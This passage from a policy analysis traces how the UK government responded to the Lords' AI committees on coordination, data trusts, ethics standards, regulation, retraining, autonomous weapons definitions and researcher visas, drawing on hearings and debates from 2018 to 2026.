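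Ministers also set up a digital inter-ministerial group. Officials told the MPs that it had "multiple members of the Cabinet really focused" on changing digital services, and called it a very significant step up in ministerial engagement. The Cabinet Office said the group was improving strategy and helping to set priorities. These officials were defending a new arrangement, and the MPs wanted more evidence that it had solved the problem. But the officials' testimony supports the Lords' reasoning of 2020, since they said clear political leadership was the key to coordinating departments. The group nearly met the peers' request for a Cabinet committee, but an inter-ministerial group is a looser body with less formal power to bind departments.

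The group had plenty to do. In the audit office's survey of 87 government bodies, 37 per cent had deployed AI and 70 per cent were piloting or planning to use it. Yet the MPs found no systematic way of gathering and sharing lessons from the pilots, so departments risked spending money to learn what others had already learned.

Putting policy and adoption in one department also revived Dinenage's objection to a single minister, which was that she feared other departments would disengage. The MPs were now "seriously concerned" about whether DSIT had enough leverage to change the rest of the public sector. They suggested placing a senior Government Digital Service officer in every department and its agencies, and asked for an implementation plan with clear accountabilities, milestones and measures of progress. DSIT already controlled some spending on high-risk AI, which the Office for AI had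 not, and it told the MPs that it was strengthening this control.

### The arrangements in 2026

By January 2026, less than five years after its ten-year strategy of 2021, the government had a different headline plan. When a peer asked that month how ministers were preparing for the risks and opportunities of AI, Lord Leong began his answer with the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which covers computing infrastructure, start-ups and skills (Hansard, 2026).

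In March 2026, the House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee was still asking for a coordinated plan for AI inside government. In a letter titled *AI efficiencies*, its chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, called the government's new digital roadmap "short on detail" about how and when its projects would make the public sector more productive. He also asked how officials had arrived at the "curiously specific" claim that AI saved each person 26 minutes a day.

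By July 2026 the government had far more formal arrangements for coordination than the Office for AI ever had. Mian (2026), the top official at DSIT, described a Digital Executive Committee, which he chairs with the support of departments' chief digital and information officers, and twice-yearly reviews of each department's progress. He also meets the heads of the other departments in a forum chaired by the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant. But the people he listed are all officials, and he wrote that departments still decide their own digital objectives and investments.

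## Which policies did the committee find slow or unfinished?

The Liaison Committee found unfinished work in six areas: data trusts, ethical standards, regulators' understanding of AI, retraining, the definition of autonomous weapons and the UK's appeal to foreign researchers. Ministers mostly replied by describing existing programmes. They made a partial concession on weapons by dropping a definition of autonomy that the peers had criticised since 2018. When the Lords debated the report in May 2022, the UK still had no retraining scheme of the kind the committee wanted, and nobody mentioned the training course the committee had demanded for regulators.

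### Data trusts and explaining how data is used

Hall and Pesenti proposed data trusts because organisations that wanted to share data for AI had to negotiate terms case by case, according to Out-Law News' *Review calls for 'data trusts' to help grow artificial intelligence*. In 2018 the AI Committee objected that people whose personal data went into a trust would have no say in its decisions, and asked for some way of representing them, such as regular consultation. In the business department (BEIS)'s *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), ministers promised to consider this.

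In early 2019 the Office for AI and Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, funded three data trust pilots, working with the Turing Institute and the non-profit Open Data Institute. In her August 2020 letter, Solloway said that trustees have a binding duty to share the data for the benefit of a particular group. To keep the trust independent, its rules may exclude data holders and users from decisions, or let them take part but stop them from dominating.

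The lawyers on the project rejected trust law as the basis for data trusts. They suggested creating the same duties through a contract or a company instead, and thought a company would suit a complicated trust whose members and purpose might change. Someone still had to build a legal model that others could copy. McFall had also asked how individuals would be consulted and represented. In her answer, Solloway discussed the organisations that hold and use data but gave no method for consulting the people the data describes. So two years on, she had no progress to report on the AI Committee's main request.

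At the October hearing, Dinenage told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that businesses had real concerns about confidentiality when sharing data with competitors, and that she was happy for the Open Data Institute to take the work forward. Taylor of the CDEI said the country did not do "nearly enough" with data trusts and similar tools. The committee agreed, and wrote that policies such as data trusts "must pick up pace" and that the government could no longer expect people to learn passively how AI used their data.

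Ministers responded with more research, including a project by the AI Council and the Ada Lovelace Institute on legal mechanisms, and £2.6 million for work on sharing data to detect online harms. On public explanation, the UK Government response cites the National Data Strategy's aim of creating "responsible data citizens" and a study which found that people lacked the vocabulary to describe their concerns about data, but neither explains what the government does with people's data.

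In May 2022 Clement-Jones said there had been too little progress on data trusts and called for urgent guidance on their legal structure. The minister, Lord Parkinson, said that trusts were already being set up, but the examples recorded in Hansard were more pilots. On public trust, Clement-Jones said that Professor Goldacre, who had just written a report on health data for the health department, had opted out of sharing his own GP records because he was not convinced they would be safe.

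### From ethical principles to national standards

The AI Committee thought the code of ethics it requested in 2018 might become the basis for law. Ministers neither accepted nor refused the request. They were still setting up the CDEI, and acknowledged that they had answered the recommendations about the CDEI only in part or not at all.

Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the House of Lords Liaison Committee in 2020 that 100 ethical codes and guidelines had appeared since 2017, and that people now broadly agreed on the principles. Applying them was harder, and she gave the example of that summer's A-level results, when an algorithm adjusted pupils' grades after the government cancelled exams. She said this showed how many ways there were to define fairness. She wanted the public involved in such choices, and praised the West Midlands Police ethics committee for including lay members.

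The Liaison Committee wanted to move from deciding on ethical principles to building them into AI systems. It wanted national standards from the CDEI in two parts, one covering the development of AI, including issues of prejudice and bias, and the other covering its use by policymakers and businesses.

Kind doubted that the government still wanted to lead the world in the safe and ethical use of data and AI, an ambition set out in the Industrial Strategy. She had heard much more about it a year earlier. She thought this was a shame but accepted that changing circumstances might explain it. Canada, by contrast, now required public bodies to assess an algorithm's impact before buying or using it.

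Dinenage said later that morning that the government took its ethical responsibilities "incredibly seriously". But when Lord Hollick asked whether an ethical framework should have a statutory footing, she said the existing legal instruments were "sufficient for now". The written reply also fits Kind's account better. In it, ministers listed their existing guidance for the public sector and promised to explore ways to be more open about algorithms there, but offered no standards for companies.

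The public sector had a transparency standard by 2022. For everyone else, the CDEI published a roadmap for AI assurance (independent checks on whether AI systems work as they should). Lord Evans found the roadmap realistic, but asked the minister how confident he was that it would reach the people offering such checks. Carey later reported in Local Government Lawyer that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) intended to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. This would be closer to what the peers wanted and have more legal force, though it would come from the data protection regulator rather than the CDEI.

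### Regulators and the question of a general AI law

Ministers agreed with the AI Committee in 2018 that blanket regulation was wrong "at this stage". But the committee was worried about the extra work for existing regulators, and asked the government to seek the National Audit Office's advice on whether those regulators had enough resources. Ministers pointed to a £10 million fund to help regulators develop new approaches, and to the £9 million Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, but did not mention the audit office.

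None of the three witnesses in the second session of 2020 wanted a general AI law right away. Simon McDougall of the ICO saw no big gap in his office's remit, because most difficult cases already involved personal data. He expected AI to be rather like cybersecurity, where most breaches come from basic errors such as unpatched servers. Taylor said some regulators were moving quickly but others had much more to do.

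Kind also warned against rushing to legislate, but she gave the best evidence that existing law fell short, which was a recent Court of Appeal ruling that facial recognition lacked a sufficient legal framework. She also complained that developers were testing new systems on the public, and suggested some kind of approval before release. That would in effect be a general rule for AI, at least for systems that affect the public.

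The committee favoured sector regulators because it concluded that cross-cutting regulation could not "currently" deal with the challenges of AI, and that regulators who knew an industry were better placed to find gaps in the rules. This only works if regulators understand AI, so the committee told the ICO to prepare a training course for them and roll it out by July 2021.

In reply, ministers described two groups. The ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom had formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum to coordinate their work on digital markets. McDougall had told the peers about it in October, before their report, so it was not a response to the report. A larger working group brought together 32 regulators and other organisations, and a sub-group chaired by the ICO would look at training needs. Ministers said the sub-group's work "may result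 in" a course but gave no date.

Law360's *UK Weighs Artificial Intelligence Training For Regulators* reported that the ICO was considering a training course for regulators. The course probably never appeared in the form the peers wanted. Clement-Jones had good reason to claim credit for one, but he did not mention it in the debate of May 2022, ten months after the peers' deadline.

He did praise the forum, which the Financial Conduct Authority had joined by then, for its progress on auditing algorithms. Both groups lasted, and ICO (2023) counted 27 regulatory authorities in the working group and said the forum had published two discussion papers on algorithms. But ICO's *Working groups and how you can work with us* describes the working group as an informal discussion forum. It can help regulators learn from each other, but it is a weak way to make sure their staff are trained.

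By 2022 Clement-Jones had changed his position on general rules. He told the Lords that year that "some horizontality" was needed, meaning some requirements that apply across every sector, particularly on accountability and transparency. He wanted regulation to include standards for risk assessment, audit and monitoring. He also pointed out that the EU's planned AI Act would apply outside the EU, so the UK would have to conform to some extent anyway. The Bishop of Oxford still preferred an approach suited to each field.

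Lord Holmes of Richmond, another former member of the AI Committee, went further in November 2023 and introduced a private member's bill, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. The bill proposed an AI Authority to look for regulatory gaps and make sure existing regulators took account of AI. So at least two former members had come to want general rules or a central body alongside the sector regulators. In the Commons, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* still endorsed the sector-by-sector approach in May 2024.

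### Retraining

In 2018 the peers hoped the National Retraining Scheme would help adults whose jobs were at risk from new technology, and they wanted industry to match the government's funding for it. At the time, ministers were still designing the scheme with the Confederation of British Industry and the Trades Union Congress.

Ministers also told the peers that the Office for National Statistics was keeping its 2017 assessment of employment prospects under review. This was misleading. According to a footnote in Solloway's letter, the statisticians produced the analysis for a one-off Cabinet Office request and never repeated it. They had since published other work, including an estimate of the probability of automation in England.

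Susskind based his gloomy forecast on the pandemic, telling the House of Lords Liaison Committee that it gave employers a strong reason to automate low-paid, face-to-face work, since machines do not fall ill or have to self-isolate. Wooldridge mostly expected jobs to change. He recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had said in 2016 that there was roughly no point in training more radiologists. Wooldridge guessed that no radiologist had lost their job to AI since, but he was "not at all optimistic" about call centres over the next 10 to 20 years. Hall said the country was "nowhere near ready" on skills, partly because many of the new jobs did not exist yet.

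The committee concluded that there was no clear sense of AI's effect on jobs. It asked for a specific training scheme to help people work alongside AI and automation. A more basic problem, according to UK Parliament's launch notice, was that around 10 per cent of British adults did not use the internet in 2018.

Ministers replied with a long list of general programmes:

- the £2.5 billion National Skills Fund;
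- a guarantee of free college courses for adults;
- 62 more courses in a free online toolkit;
- £8 million for digital boot camps;
- new AI apprenticeships.

Any of these measures might help someone whose job AI had changed, but none was the scheme the peers had asked for, and the reply no longer mentioned the National Retraining Scheme. The Prime Minister had announced the college courses in September 2020, and at the hearing Hall had welcomed his speech, so the peers already knew about the plans when they asked for something more specific.

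There is a decent case for general programmes, since a narrow scheme could easily prepare people for the wrong jobs if nobody knows which ones AI will change. Ministers did not make this argument, but cited a World Economic Forum estimate that automation would displace 75 million jobs worldwide between 2018 and 2022 and create 133 million. Even if that was right, a British call centre worker could learn very little from a worldwide total about where their next job would come from or how to train for it.

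Clement-Jones told the Lords in 2022 that the boot camps and local skills partnerships were welcome but "greatly underresourced and only a patchwork". Parkinson mentioned more flexible training routes into digital work, but most of his figures were for postgraduate study, including 2,000 more scholarships for conversion courses and 1,000 more PhD places. These scholarships and places would produce more AI specialists, which was a different aim from helping people whose jobs were at risk.

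### The definition of autonomous weapons

In 2018, the British armed forces defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". This would exclude a weapon that picks out and attacks targets on its own but does not understand what its commander is trying to achieve. The AI Committee said the definition was out of step with other governments' and limited Britain's part in international talks. It asked ministers to have a panel of military and AI experts agree a new one within eight months. The Ministry of Defence replied that it had no plans to change the definition.

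In August 2020 Solloway gave much the same answer, saying that the UK "does not intend to change its definition" because countries meeting at the United Nations had not agreed on a common one. In November the Prime Minister announced an Autonomy Development Centre for military AI. The Liaison Committee said the failure to align the definition would inhibit the centre's work, and that the centre must make fixing this its first priority.

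In their February 2021 reply, ministers instead said the UK had accepted NATO's definition, under which an autonomous system decides and acts to achieve goals within set limits, and may do so in unpredictable ways. This definition does not require the system to understand anyone's intent. Ministers also said the Ministry of Defence had "no operative definition" of autonomous weapons.

The two answers could both be true, because the old British definition covered autonomous systems in general and the UK may never have had one for weapons. But McFall had asked specifically about weapons, and Solloway's reference to "its definition" implied that one existed. Six months later, the government had changed the general definition after all, and the peers had learned that there was no separate one for weapons.

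Ministers still argued that they had no agreed standard to align with. Their own table of definitions weakens this argument, because the United States, the Non-Aligned Movement and the International Committee of the Red Cross all describe a weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Ministers were right that there was no consensus, since France has a much narrower definition that requires a total absence of human supervision. But Britain could have adopted the more common wording for its own use without waiting for a treaty.

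In the 2022 debate, Clement-Jones acknowledged the change on NATO's terms but complained that there was still no comprehensive definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Lord Browne thought the government's reply alone justified the word "complacency" in the report's title. Parkinson promised an updated statement of the government's position that summer, alongside a defence AI strategy.

### Competitiveness, visas and the summit

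The first panel's two-to-one verdict that the UK had become less competitive deserves little weight, since the witnesses gave one-word answers at the end of the session, with no time to explain them. Wooldridge's earlier evidence is more useful. He recruited researchers for Oxford, and said that the best could get an outstanding salary anywhere, so Britain had always relied on its reputation as a stable, liberal and meritocratic society. He said that reputation had "taken a bit of a battering", and warned against sending the message that foreigners were not welcome. Hall was more optimistic, saying that international students were still coming to study AI, even from China during the pandemic. She said the biggest problem was a shortage of people to teach them.

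Ministers told the peers that Britain ranked third in a global AI index, behind the United States and China. The ranking is good evidence that Britain was strong in AI, but it doesn't show whether it was improving, because it could have stayed third while falling further behind the top two.

The committee concluded that the UK was still attractive, but that it would be "a cause for great concern" if the country became less welcoming to top researchers, or even seemed to. It said that changes to the immigration rules must help AI research, not obstruct it. In 2018 the peers had asked specifically for more visas for AI developers who fell short of the "exceptional talent" standard, perhaps by adding machine learning to the list of shortage occupations. Ministers had replied that they were doubling the number of exceptional talent visas, which did not help those developers.

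In its reply dated 24 February 2021, the government said that a fast-track visa for leading scientists "will open on 20 February". The visa had opened in February 2020, ten months before the committee reported. Whoever drafted the reply seems to have copied an old announcement, so ministers were answering a new warning with a measure the peers could already have taken into account.

Ministers also cited a survey in which 35 per cent of AI researchers named Britain as a likely place to work in the next three years, second only to the United States. In the same survey, 44 per cent called visa and immigration problems serious in the UK, while nearly 70 per cent of those based in the US said the same of America. The UK compares well, but 44 per cent is still a lot. By May 2022 Clement-Jones was reporting strong concerns about research visas, and the UK had still not gained the access to EU research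 funding that ministers had announced in their reply.

The AI Committee's most ambitious international proposal was a global summit in London by the end of 2019, where governments, companies, academics and civil society would develop a common ethical framework for AI. The government's 2018 reply listed its new AI bodies and the AI Sector Deal but did not mention a summit. When McFall asked again, Solloway wrote that the government was working with the industry on London Tech Week, an annual event "open to all countries". She also noted that the UK had signed up to AI principles from the OECD and the G20. Those principles contributed to a common framework, but London Tech Week did not, because it is a week of conferences where governments do not negotiate.

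The Liaison Committee did not repeat the request in its conclusions. It welcomed the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum that Britain had helped found. The government eventually held a global AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but the summit focused on the safety of the most advanced models rather than a general code of ethics.
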